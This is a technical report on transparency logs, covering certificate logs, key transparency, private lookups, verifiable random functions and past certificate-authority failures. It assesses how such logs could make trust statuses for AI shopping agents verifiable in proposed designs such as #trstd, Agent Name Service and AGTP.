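Developers leave out checks that slow an agent down, expose its user or need data the agent does not have. In 2022, for example, most browsers accepted a log operator's promise to publish a certificate and never checked whether it had been kept, because the lookup would have told the operator which site the user was visiting. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the proposed ways around this and found crucial limitations. Trust data raise the same problem, but an authority has thousands of subjects while certificate logs have billions of entries, and some methods that fail for certificates need few resources at that smaller size.

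### An agent without a memory

A consistency proof connects a new checkpoint to an older one, so it is useless to an agent that has no older one. Storing a checkpoint takes almost no space, but many shopping agents keep nothing from one task to the next. An agent that loses its checkpoints can no longer expose a forked history it was shown. McMillion calls this loss of stored data "state loss" and warns that an attacker may be able to trigger it.

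McMillion advises operators to make the log's monitoring window much shorter than the usual time between such losses. For a messaging app that stays on a phone for years, a day is short enough. For an agent that lasts ten minutes, the window would have to be about a minute. Each shop would then check 1,440 distinguished entries a day instead of one, which comes to roughly 3 MB of proofs a day if each check takes four lookups.

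The company that runs the agents can instead store one checkpoint for all of them. A new agent loads the stored checkpoint, asks the log for proofs and saves the newer checkpoint. Laurie and colleagues added a request to Certificate Transparency 2.0 that returns the inclusion proof and the consistency proof together, so this takes one exchange. The store must accept only checkpoints that provably extend the one it holds. Otherwise, when two agents work at once, one could overwrite a newer checkpoint with an older one. Sharing also protects users, because if each user's agent kept its own checkpoint, the log's operator could recognise a returning agent by the log size it asked to start from.

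An agent that relies on cosigned checkpoints does not need to store any history, because the witnesses store it. But if too many witnesses are dishonest, an agent without its own history has no other defence.

The shop could supply the proofs the agent needs. Valsorda's keyserver packs everything into one short text. pkg.go.dev's *proof* (2026) lists its four fields as the entry's position, the hashes of the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and optional extra data. Valsorda calls such bundles "spicy signatures" because they can go anywhere an ordinary signature can. For a log with 100,000 entries and seven Ed25519 cosignatures, a bundle takes about 2 kB. McMillion describes the same idea for messaging, where a sender looks up their own entry and passes the result to the recipient, who verifies it without contacting the log.

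A shop will present the bundle that suits it, so if the authority revokes the shop at noon, the shop can keep presenting the bundle it fetched that morning. Agents therefore have to reject old bundles, and each bundle has to prove that the status is the latest version, which Valsorda's format alone does not do. If agents accept bundles up to an hour old, 50,000 shops will together fetch 1.2 million bundles a day, slightly more than the million answers a day that the authority in the earlier examples already signs.

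Getting shops to participate is harder. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a study in which at most 0.015% of domains had installed the extra web addresses that browser gossip needed. #trstd has an advantage because its shops already place a tag in their pages and could deliver the bundle the same way. An agent that finds no bundle must query the log directly.

### Asking without naming the shop

A private log lookup would hide little in #trstd as it stands, because the agent has already sent the authority the full URL of the page, and the authority would probably run the log too. Private lookups would be worth the overhead if someone else ran the log, or if the answer came from the shop or a cache.

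Chrome's occasional check of log promises with Google is the best-known private lookup in use. According to DeBlasio (2023), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, it doesn't run for users who switch off the browser's Safe Browsing protections. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked the engineers for details. From their replies, the procedure is as follows:

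1. Chrome selects one connection in 10,000 and picks one of the certificate's log promises at random.
2. It stops if the promise is on a downloaded list of 1,024 popular ones.
3. Otherwise it sends Google the beginning of the promise's hash.
4. Google returns all the hashes it knows with that beginning, and Chrome looks for the full hash among them.
5. If the hash is missing, Chrome sends Google the details. A browser may send at most three such reports in its lifetime.

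According to Chrome's *sct_reporting_service.cc*, the request in step 3 contains only the short prefix, its length and a brief description of the browser, and is sent without cookies. Google learns that the promise is one of *k* with the same prefix, a property known as *k*-anonymity.

The number *k* overstates the protection, because people don't visit all sites equally. Lehmkuhl pointed out that over 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains. After discarding the unlikely candidates, Google would usually be left with about two. DeBlasio, who works on Chrome, agreed that the team had overlooked this, but considered the loss of privacy small because lookups are rare. He also wrote that the system finds unintended faults in logs and "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack".

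An agent could look up shops in the same way. With 50,000 shops, about 195 share the same first eight bits of a hash. If 1,000 shops receive most of the orders, only about four of those 195 are likely to be the one the agent is looking up. A verifiable map suits this method because all the shops with the same first eight bits sit below one node of the tree. The agent needs only eight more hashes to connect that node to the root, which lets it verify all 195 entries at once and confirm that the server has left none out.

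Downloading everything reveals even less. Meiklejohn and colleagues ruled this out for certificates because the hashes of 5.8 billion certificates take up 185.6 GB. But the statuses of 50,000 shops fit in a 12.5 kB vector, which an agent can easily fetch in advance, as CTng's browsers do with revocations. The numbered list of domain names takes about 1 MB, but it changes slowly and can come with the agent's software. Full entries with ratings and certifications would take 50 MB, at a kilobyte each. A company can copy that much for all its agents, but a new agent can't download it before every purchase.

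A relay, or proxy, hides the agent among the relay's other users at that moment, as long as the relay doesn't cooperate with the log. That condition is a problem for Google because it offers a browser and also runs logs. Brave and Apple already relay their users' Safe Browsing queries.

Private information retrieval hides the question itself. In the simplest form, two servers hold the same table *x₁ … xₙ*. Suppose the table has four entries and the agent wants the third:

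1. It picks a random set of positions, say {1, 4}, and sends it to the first server.
2. It adds position 3 to the set, or removes it if it is already there, and sends the result, {1, 3, 4}, to the second server.
3. Each server combines the entries in its set with the operation ⊕ (exclusive or), under which two equal values cancel out. The replies are *x₁ ⊕ x₄* and *x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄*.
4. The agent combines the two replies, and only *x₃* is left.

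Each server sees a random set that doesn't reveal the agent's choice, but if the two servers compare their sets, they learn the choice immediately. For 50,000 shops, each set takes 6.25 kB to describe, and each server has to process about half the table for every query.

Better schemes cut the traffic. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that one by Kales, Omolola and Ramacher took about a second of server time and 6 kB of data for a log of 268 million certificates, compared with 3.5 seconds and 625 kB for an earlier scheme. Another, tested on three million records, answered in a millisecond with about 1 kB, but only after preparation that took 11 seconds and 10 MB. A browser can reuse that preparation for many queries, but an agent without a memory must repeat it each time. Slides published by Transparency.dev show the same trade-off in newer schemes. One needs a 37 kB query and 8 MB of stored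 parameters, while another stores nothing and needs a 3 MB query.

The comparison of methods below is for 50,000 shops, with one kilobyte per entry and half a kilobyte per inclusion proof. It excludes the checkpoint, which adds the same amount each time.

| Method | What others learn | Data per check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | the log learns who asks and about which shop | 1.5 kB |
| Lookup by eight-bit prefix | the log learns who asks, and 195 candidates | 195 kB |
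| Lookup through a relay | the log learns the shop, the relay learns who asks | 1.5 kB |
| Simple two-server retrieval | nothing, unless the servers cooperate | 16 kB |
| All statuses in advance | nothing about the shop | 12.5 kB, plus the list of names |
| Bundle from the shop | nothing the shop does not already know | 1.5 kB |

The bundle is the best choice where shops offer it, and the full list of statuses is the best fallback. Private retrieval is worthwhile only for an agent that needs a complete entry and has no operator to copy the table.

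Even when a lookup is perfectly private, the checkpoint can reveal which entry the agent looked up. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a malicious log that creates a separate checkpoint for every proof. A client that later asks for a consistency proof from that checkpoint reveals which entry it looked up. Honest logs can cause the same leak by accident. In late 2021, checkpoints fetched 30 seconds apart from the logs for certificates expiring in 2023 differed by a median of 1.75 entries. Cosigned checkpoints prevent this leak because the agent never has to send them back. A trust log can also refresh all its proofs hourly against a single checkpoint, so that every shop presents the same one.

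The agent faces the problem again when it finds an entry missing, because a useful report has to name the shop. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss a cryptographic proof that a promised entry is missing, without revealing which one. The proof takes over five seconds to produce, is larger than 333 kB, and leaves the auditor who receives it unable to investigate. A company can protect users more simply by reporting in its own name on behalf of thousands of agents.

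### What a public record exposes

A log also creates risks for the shops. If anyone can read the list of statuses, competitors can see who the authority's customers are, and accusations stay visible even after they are withdrawn. Many privacy laws let people demand the deletion of their personal data, which matters for sole traders because their business records are also personal data.

Hashing the shops' names doesn't hide them, because domain names are easy to guess. A verifiable random function (VRF) prevents this. It works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. In a common construction, the authority has a private number *a* and a public key *A = aB*, as with signatures. It turns the shop's domain name into a point *P* on the curve and computes

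*V = aP*.

The hash of *V* becomes the shop's label in the log. An outsider can compute *P* but not *V*. To prove that *V* is correct, the authority picks a secret number *r*, hashes *A*, *P*, *V*, *rB* and *rP* into a number *c*, and sends *V*, *c* and

*s = r + c·a*.

The verifier computes *sB − cA* and *sP − cV*. If *V* is genuine, these equal *rB* and *rP*, and hashing them with the other points gives *c* again. Each name has exactly one valid label, so the authority can't show the shop one label and agents another.

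Valsorda added a VRF to his keyserver in fewer than 130 lines of code. People can still look up any address they already know, at a limited rate, but nobody can extract the whole list from the log. A trust log could work the same way, so that a regulator or customer could check any named shop but competitors could not simply download all the revocations.

The status needs protection too, and with only four possible values it is even easier to guess. The authority can therefore publish a commitment,

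*C = H(k ‖ name ‖ status)*,

where *k* is a long random number, called the opening. Anyone who receives *k* can check the status against *C*, and without it *C* reveals nothing. In the IETF's design, an auditor therefore sees only VRF labels and commitments. It learns how many changes there are and roughly when, but not whose they are. McMillion also lets operators add fake changes to hide the real rate. A trust authority should not do this, because fake changes would also hide a mass revocation.

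Commitments make deletion possible in an append-only log. Suppose a sole trader asks for erasure on 1 March. The authority can delete the opening and the underlying data that day, so nobody can recover the status from the log. It can also remove the VRF label from the newest table, but older tables contain the label too and must be kept until the proofs that depend on them expire. If proofs last at most 90 days, the label is gone by 30 May. Until then, the authority can still recompute the label from the trader's name, so a regulator might not consider the erasure complete.

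Erasure also lets a dishonest authority destroy evidence. The authority could delete the opening of a false revocation and blame a deletion request or a lost database. Valsorda notes that losing the original data looks the same from outside as hiding something malicious, so his server saves the data before adding the hash to the log. His monitoring tool raises an error if it finds a hash with no matching original. Shops should keep their own copies of the openings so they can prove what the log once recorded about them.

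An authority could also publish a shop's revocation status openly and encrypt the reason so that only the shop can read it. This would be a good use of a method that *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes for records of what AI agents do. A service that an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed log. The owner finds the receipts through a hash of the agent's access token. But the hash and the identifier of the service's key stay unencrypted, so anyone reading the log can count how often the holder of one token used each service. If the owner loses the private key, the receipts become unreadable.

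### When the proof isn't there yet

An honest log may not yet contain an entry when an agent asks for it. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite measurements in which certificate logs took up to 12 hours to publish a new checkpoint. Newer designs reduce this delay. Sunlight, a design for certificate logs, assigns an entry its place in the log before issuing a promise to include it, and the IETF's key transparency design adds new values immediately and issues no promises. Copies of a log can still lag. Trusted Shops expects that agents may not find an entry immediately after receiving an answer, and has considered advising them to retry after, for example, 30 seconds.

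The agent can refuse the purchase, wait and retry, or buy now and have someone check later. Let *p* be the probability that the missing proof conceals a false "verified", *L* the amount the buyer would lose and *w* the cost of waiting. Buying now makes sense if

*p·L < w*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1% and the user would pay ten cents to avoid a 30-second wait. The expected loss on a $12 cable is 1.2 cents, so the agent should buy now. On a $1,500 laptop it is $1.50, so the agent should wait. If the log takes until tomorrow and the laptop's price may rise by then, waiting might cost $5, so the agent should buy now. If *p* were 1%, the expected loss on the laptop would be $15, and the agent should wait even until tomorrow.

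Nobody has measured *p*, but the age of the status is a good guide to it. If the status changed a minute ago, the proof is often missing for harmless reasons. A missing proof is a warning sign when the status has supposedly been in the log since last year, and the agent should then be suspicious of even a small purchase.

The formula also applies to one purchase at a time, which a fraudulent shop can exploit. If agents are known to skip the proof below $20, the shop can sell 10,000 non-existent cables for $12 each and collect $120,000. Small purchases therefore need a later audit, even though none justifies a delay on its own. The agent may no longer be running by then, so its operator has to keep the signed answer and any promise from the log, and request the proof once the merge delay has passed. If the proof is still missing, the operator can cancel the order or dispute the payment, and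 warn its other agents.

Chrome's sampling rate would be far too low for auditing purchases. If an operator audited one purchase in 10,000, a hundred lies by the authority would have a 1% chance of being discovered, and the authority could tell about 6,900 lies before that chance reached 50%. Purchases are much rarer than web connections, and the operator already knows about each one, so it can audit them all.

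For the laptop, a later audit is a poor substitute because the money may be unrecoverable. The agent should retry, and if the proof doesn't arrive, buy from another shop or ask the user. But if agents always refuse to buy without a proof, anyone who can hold back proofs can block a shop's sales. An authority that wants to hurt a shop could do this without penalty, because a delay leaves no signed evidence. Trusted Shops leaves the decision to the agent's own default policy when the authority is unreachable and no valid stored answer exists. Operators should at least record every refusal and tell the shop, so that a shop whose proofs are always late can find out why its orders have stopped.

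## How well has public logging worked where it is in use?

People searching public logs have caught several certificate authorities issuing certificates without permission, which led browsers to stop trusting some of those authorities. Other false certificates sat in the logs for as long as 18 months because nobody searched for them. Published lists of log failures include no case of an operator deliberately keeping two histories, but today's checks would probably miss an operator that deceived only a few people.

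### The break-in that prompted logging

In 2011 an unknown attacker took control of the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued certificates for other people's domains. DigiNotar knew of the break-in by 19 July at the latest, according to Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency. On 28 August, 40 days later, someone used one of the certificates to impersonate Google and intercept the connections of users in Iran. Investigators counted at least 531 false certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no complete record of them.

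DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its removal from browsers also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The Dutch government relied on one of DigiNotar's root certificates, and without it people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market.

Google launched the first log in March 2013, according to Transparency.dev. Certificate authorities had little to gain from taking part because, as Educated Guesswork points out, logging did not make their own customers safer. An attacker could still get a false certificate for those customers from a different authority. Google therefore planned to make Chrome accept only logged certificates. The threat became credible only once most authorities were already logging, because a browser that rejected too many websites would have lost its users. Chrome and Apple began enforcing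 the rule in 2018.

### Misconduct that came to light

In 2015 Google's log monitor detected a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued as a test without Google's authorisation. According to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*, Symantec had issued over 100 such test certificates for 76 domains over several years. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. In 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, searched the logs and found over 100 more certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks, including some for example.com. The investigation that followed uncovered further misconduct, and all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec.

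A year later Ayer's monitor alerted him to an unauthorised certificate for test.com from the authority Certinomis. Further searches of the logs turned up more, and Mozilla withdrew its trust in Certinomis. Ayer, rather than the owners of example.com and test.com, discovered both cases, because he knew that these certificates looked wrong.

Logs played a smaller part in the major platforms' decision to drop WoSign. In 2015 two people separately obtained certificates from WoSign for domains they did not control, including GitHub's. WoSign learned of the errors but did not tell browser makers, its annual audit report did not include them, and the public found out only a year later. Mozilla also concluded in 2016 that WoSign had backdated certificates to evade a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. WoSign promised to log all its certificates, but the platforms dropped it anyway.

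Educated Guesswork observes that many problems at certificate authorities are plain mistakes, which nobody tries to hide. Logging suits these well.

### Twelve certificates for one address

On 3 September 2025, Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) drew attention to three valid certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, which translates domain names into network addresses. The Croatian certificate authority Fina had issued them without Cloudflare's permission. Someone who held the private keys and could intercept a user's traffic could have posed as the service if the user's software trusted Fina.

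Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve unauthorized certificates and reports no evidence of misuse. Fina, a certificate authority, issued the first on 18 February 2024, 563 days before Cloudflare's team reacted. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, five within 33 minutes and four after 19 to 42 days. The oldest of the other three had been valid for more than three months. Fina had thus repeatedly issued and revoked certificates for a well-known address without the address's owner noticing, even though the certificates were in public logs.

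Cloudflare was better placed to notice than almost anyone, since it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. It identified three failures of its own:

- The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to network addresses instead of names.
- Cloudflare has so many legitimate certificates that its staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.
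- Because of this noise, it had not switched on alerts for all its domains.

Its staff also misjudged two reports that outsiders submitted through its vulnerability programme shortly before the message that finally reached the right team.

Others acted quickly once Cloudflare knew about the certificates. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, blocked them about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, and Fina revoked the last of them within 18 hours. By the evening of 4 September, people in the discussion Zhang started had found other suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for an address assigned to Oracle.

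Even this late discovery depended on luck. Most DNS software accepts unlogged certificates, so Fina's would have worked there even if they had never been logged. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates had reached the logs because of an error during internal testing.

### How much do monitors miss?

Monitoring services sometimes fail to find certificates that are in the logs. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, tested five services in late 2018. They looked up the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 others chosen at random from the top million, which together had 3,000,431 certificates. No service returned every certificate for every website. For some websites, even the combined results of all five were probably incomplete. Few website owners could monitor the logs themselves, because keeping up with the necessary ones meant downloading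 at least 28 GB a day.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, repeated the searches every day for 52 days in early 2020, with six services and about 4,000 domains. They combined the services' results into a reference list of 964,050 certificates and checked each service against it:

| Service | Missed on at least one day | Never returned |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
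| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

All the certificates that crt.sh missed were only delayed, by up to about six days. Most of SSLMate's misses came from server errors that it reported, so a careful user would have known to search again. The other services had faults that a user could not see. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results, and Facebook's service lost certificates between pages of results. After Sun and colleagues reported that fault, Facebook limited results to the 10,000 oldest, and for microsoft.com it then returned only expired certificates.

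An attacker could exploit some of these faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for "www.facebook.com", even though browsers treat the two names as the same.

The percentages are from 2020 and don't describe the services today. They may have been too favourable even then, because the reference list could not include a certificate that all six services missed. But Cloudflare had the same kind of fault in 2025, when its monitoring missed certificates for network addresses.

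### When logs break their own rules

Ayer has also kept track of the logs' own failures. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the log's working life:

| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Operator never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 |
| Operator added certificates too late | 5 |
| Outage of several days | 5 |
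| Two conflicting checkpoints | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 |
| Entry that did not match the tree | 1 |
| Stolen or exposed private key | 1 |

Broken promises account for 11 of the 23. Ayer recommends that operators sign a promise only after storing a new checkpoint that includes the entry. The logs' record is good evidence in favour of a trust log that offers only inclusion proofs.

The conflicting checkpoints look like a split view from outside, but all four came from accidents. In 2016 an operator used the same key for a real log and a test log. In 2017 another operator made a mistake while recovering its database. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to the storage of its production system, which ruined two logs.

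Monitors can detect an error of a single bit. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor calculated a root hash for the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, which did not match the operator's signed checkpoint. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the error to one entry. Ayer flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn until the result fitted the tree, which showed that one bit had changed, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the wrong root and could not repair the log. Websites were unaffected because each certificate also carried a promise from at least one other log.

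These cases show that monitors notice conflicts when both versions reach the public. They reveal little about deliberate attacks, in which an operator would show the second version only to its victim. Browsers would not expose such an operator, because they never adopted gossip. The lack of a documented split view is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

Newer logs have stricter limits on how long they can take to add a certificate. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports a 30-minute slowdown in a log whose limit is 60 seconds instead of the usual 24 hours. During the slowdown, the log rejected most submissions but met the limit for every certificate it accepted. One to three of its checkpoints were late.

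### What browsers require in 2026

Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Brave reject a certificate unless it comes with enough promises from logs to record it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) compares their rules, which require promises from two different log operators, and a third promise if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. Each browser trusts logs from seven or eight operators. None of the four checks inclusion proofs, and only Chrome audits a sample of promises afterwards. Kong and colleagues counted 13 organisations that run monitors.

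Browsers enforce these rules. In March 2023 they rejected over 150,000 certificates that authorities had issued within a week, according to SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023).

But a promise to log a certificate does not guarantee that the certificate appears in a log. In *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025), a discussion among certificate specialists, Jeremy Rowley doubted that any browser required authorities to log their certificates. According to *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a blog post by the certificate seller Certera, Chrome has since 15 June 2026 required all the authorities it trusts to log every certificate they issue. The rule should also help DNS software that never checks for logging, but it would not have covered Fina, which Chrome does not trust.

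Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol, to test whether Certificate Transparency always identifies the guilty party. Certificate Transparency does so only if at least one of the logs behind a certificate is honest. A dishonest authority can choose which logs to use, so two dishonest log operators out of seven are enough to hide a false certificate. If browsers audited every certificate the way Chrome audits its sample, this weakness would disappear.

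Treitz also found that exchanging checkpoints can expose a dishonest log but not a dishonest certificate authority, because the checkpoint does not contain the authority's signature. Accusing the authority requires the signed certificate, and a log entry without the signature would allow the log's operator to frame the authority. A trust log should therefore store each status change with the authority's signature on it.

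### Key transparency in messaging

Messaging services have more recently put verifiable maps into wide use. Meta announced key transparency for WhatsApp in April 2023, and Cloudflare became an outside auditor of WhatsApp's key directory in 2024. Apple introduced a version for iMessage in late 2023. Educated Guesswork notes that Apple's version uses gossip, which browsers never managed. Gossip is easier for iMessage because the apps already exchange messages with one another.

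Signal has published the code of its key transparency server. According to the minutes of an IETF meeting, *keytrans* (2025), Signal and Cloudflare have each written software for auditing it, in different programming languages. This reduces the risk that a single bug affects both auditing programs. At the same meeting, the working group reported that its design now lets an auditor start at any point in a log. The audit doesn't cover changes made before that point, so users need to know when the auditor started.

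There is much less evidence on how well public logs of users' keys work than on certificate logs. There is no well-known case of an auditor or user catching a provider handing out false keys, and nobody has published a study of key auditors comparable to the tests of certificate monitors. This could mean that providers have been honest or that the checks have missed something. Even an audit that found no problems would not show which is true, because auditors do not judge whether a new key belongs to the user.

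### Would the same conditions hold for trust data?

*The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) credits the survival of website certificates to observability, short-lived credentials and active enforcement. #trstd answers are already short-lived, usually lasting a day or less. Observability and enforcement are harder to achieve because they require agents to refuse unlogged data, shops or others to read the log, and someone to be able to punish the authority.

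Ayer (2018) points out in *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* that logging works only if software rejects anything that hasn't been logged. #trstd agents can't apply this rule until the planned log exists, but AI companies may find it easier to demand a log than Google did. Chrome could not reject most of the web, whereas a shopping agent can ignore a trust authority and still shop, with less information. A few large AI companies could therefore make logging a condition for using an authority's answers.

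The log of status changes in the earlier examples would be far easier to monitor than certificate logs. It would gain about 274 entries a day, while a certificate monitor in 2018 had to process roughly five million. A merchants' association could copy the whole log and compare every entry with its list of members. A shop whose status changes twice a year would get so few alerts that it could read them all, whereas Cloudflare struggled to pick out false certificates among its many real ones.

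Monitoring a public log is less effective against fraudulent shops that the authority lists as verified, because nobody can spot a false verification without investigating the shop. Ayer, by contrast, could tell that something was wrong with a certificate for test.com without knowing who owned the domain.

Browser makers can punish authorities because they decide which ones their users' software trusts. For example, Chrome plans to reject certificates from authorities that use a common type of key, called P-256, from 15 March 2027. About a quarter of all unexpired certificates come from such authorities, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). AI companies have similar power over trust authorities through their agents' allowlists, but removing #trstd's only authority would disrupt the companies' own agents, much as DigiNotar's removal disrupted Dutch public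 services.

Browsers have since found a gentler method. Cloudflare notes that Chrome and Mozilla announced they would stop trusting certificates that the authority Entrust issued after November 2024. Older certificates kept working, which gave customers time to switch authorities. AI companies could likewise keep accepting statuses that a trust authority logged before a certain date and refuse any new ones. As in PKISN, the cut-off should depend on when the log received a statement, because an authority about to lose its business has a strong reason to backdate, as WoSign did. The method would also give shops time to move, but #trstd currently has no other authority to switch to.

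## Which safeguards do the designs for AI agents include?

Designs for AI agents so far include only some of the safeguards used for website certificates and encryption keys. None of seven current designs gives an agent full proof that a status is the latest. Only one, a registry for about 600 AI agents, already runs with witnesses, according to its operators.

The same six questions apply to each design. Does a log record every new status? Does it record every withdrawal? Does it supply consistency proofs? Do independent witnesses cosign its checkpoints? Can an agent prove that it holds the latest status? Must the agent check any of this before it acts?

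### The log that Trusted Shops postponed

A #trstd agent must check an answer's signature, its expiry time and whether it matches the request, and has no log to consult. Trusted Shops decided in March 2026 to start with signed answers and add a public log later. It deferred protection against silent revocation, backdating and misconduct by the authority until the log is added. Trusted Shops lists four open issues with the log and describes its roadmap as a direction, not a commitment.

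Trusted Shops has yet to specify signed checkpoints, consistency proofs and a role for outside monitors in its log design. This is a good reason not to make agents depend on the log yet, but it doesn't justify a long delay, because Certificate Transparency and the C2SP witness protocol already cover most of these parts. Trusted Shops mainly has to decide what to log. It plans to log every answer, which could reveal far more about shoppers than logging only status changes.

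Because of replication lag, an agent that looks for its answer in the log straight away may not find it yet. This happens only if the authority answers before logging. If it logged first, it could send the inclusion proof with the answer, and the agent would have nothing to look up. The extra wait could be short. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of under half a second for the median time to log an event.

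Trusted Shops also worries that a fully compromised authority could publish a false root hash undetected. The company concludes that the log can deter such an attack but not prevent it. The log as planned would hardly deter it, because the authority could keep separate trees for agents A and B and give each a correct inclusion proof. Trusted Shops suggests that several authorities might one day check one another, but it has postponed having more than one. Witnesses could check the authority without being authorities themselves.

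Finally, the plan contains no consistency proofs. Agents would have to store earlier root hashes to use them, and Trusted Shops expects that most early agents won't. That is probably right, since many agents keep nothing between tasks. But monitors need these proofs whether or not agents use them, and so do witnesses, which keep the old root hash on the agents' behalf. Without consistency proofs, a witness would have to download at least the hash of every answer, about 32 MB a day for a million daily answers. A consistency proof takes about a kilobyte, so adding these proofs would make it much easier to catch a false root hash.

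### Agent Name Service v2

Agent Name Service (ANS) is a registry of AI agents. In an example from Courtney and colleagues, an AI agent that sends out a supplier's invoices is due to receive $50,000 from a company. Before paying, the company's agent must find out whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier. A registration authority confirms that whoever registers an agent controls its domain name. The authority also issues a certificate and records registrations, renewals, revocations and expiries in a log. The log's operator supplies inclusion and consistency proofs.

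The agent making the call chooses how much to check:

| Tier | What the calling agent checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | the other agent's ordinary website certificate |
| Silver | also the certificate's fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records |
| Gold | also the registration's entry in the log |

A tier describes what the caller checked, so two callers can reach different tiers for the same registered agent. If the log is unreachable, the caller falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. Anyone who can block the connection to the log can therefore hide a revocation recorded there from the caller. Falling back may be acceptable for a weather query, but for a $50,000 transfer the caller should wait.

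Silver may not reveal the revocation either. In Courtney and colleagues' example, the registration authority revokes an agent and returns a list of DNS records for the agent's host to delete. If a fraudulent host leaves them in place and the caller doesn't check whether the certificate has been revoked, the agent still passes.

In the last step of the draft's most thorough check, the caller confirms that the agent's current state matches the latest log entry. But as with any plain append-only log, the caller relies on the operator to identify the latest entry about that agent.

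Courtney and colleagues rely on a public ledger instead of witnesses to prevent a split view. The log's operator publishes its root hashes on the ledger, but none of the five steps in the thorough ("Gold") check involves reading it. A caller can therefore complete a Gold check with a checkpoint that the operator never published there.

The draft also provides for monitors, but they watch the registered agents instead of the log. They compare each agent's DNS records and description with what the log contains. If enough monitors report a mismatch and the registration authority confirms it, the authority logs a "suppression", and directories stop listing the agent. The authority can reverse a suppression but not a revocation. Logging suppressions helps guard against silent revocation, because even a temporary withdrawal leaves a public entry.

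However, the ANS log covers only identity. Security audits and reputation come from other organisations, and separate providers combine them into a signed trust score. Courtney and colleagues leave these scores to a companion specification. A provider could therefore give two agents different scores for the same supplier without leaving a trace in the log. For a shopping agent, these scores are the closest equivalent to #trstd's answers.

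### AGTP: a log that only its operator can fill

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a log for the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), another proposed system for communication between AI agents. A "governance platform" registers the agents and runs the log. The log must accept five kinds of event: an agent's registration, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and deprecation. Each entry after the registration gives a reason, the old state and the new one. If a platform suspended an agent on Friday and reinstated it on Monday, it would have to publish two entries.

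Revocations are difficult for outsiders to find. Version 02 of the draft, from May 2026, defines requests for a checkpoint, a receipt, an inclusion proof and a consistency proof, but none for listing the log's entries or finding those about one agent. To retrieve the receipt for a revocation, an outsider must already know the hash of the revocation entry. The required checks don't include looking for a revocation either. A verifier only has to confirm that the log contains the original registration, which remains true after the platform revokes the agent.

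The same version also has a circular rule for identifiers:

1. The platform writes the agent's founding document and logs it under an identifier. The log may accept the entry only if that identifier is the hash of the document.
2. The platform receives a receipt containing the inclusion proof and inserts it into the document.
3. The platform hashes the completed document to obtain the agent's permanent identifier.

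The document changes between steps 1 and 3, so the two hashes differ. The log would list the registration under one identifier and any later revocation under another. Hood could fix this by leaving the receipt out of the hash.

Hood presents the platform's signing of every entry as a strength, because it prevents AI agents from forging their own records. This helps with auditing agents but gives no protection against the platform, which issues and signs the statements and runs the log. Certificate Transparency lets outsiders submit entries, but this design does not, so agent B could not add a signed revocation that the platform had never logged.

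Hood acknowledges that a platform could run two parallel logs. He says a monitor would detect this by seeing two checkpoints of the same size with different roots. But the platform can show every monitor the same log and show the other only to its victim. Witnesses would make this harder, but Hood has left them to a later version. His related draft on trust, dated 30 October 2026, cites version 03 of the log protocol.

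That related draft, *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), makes the log optional. A platform can place an agent in the highest trust tier by logging its registration, confirming control of a domain name, or confirming control of both a domain name and a blockchain address. Hood treats all three methods as equally strong. They may establish an agent's identity equally well, but only logging leaves a public record of what the platform did. A platform that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose one of the other two.

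The platform or another issuer also signs a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent and the time it computed the score. Hood recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when someone relies on it for a purchase. For agents that make purchases, he also advises issuers to refresh the score at least every five minutes. A score refreshed every five minutes would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time.

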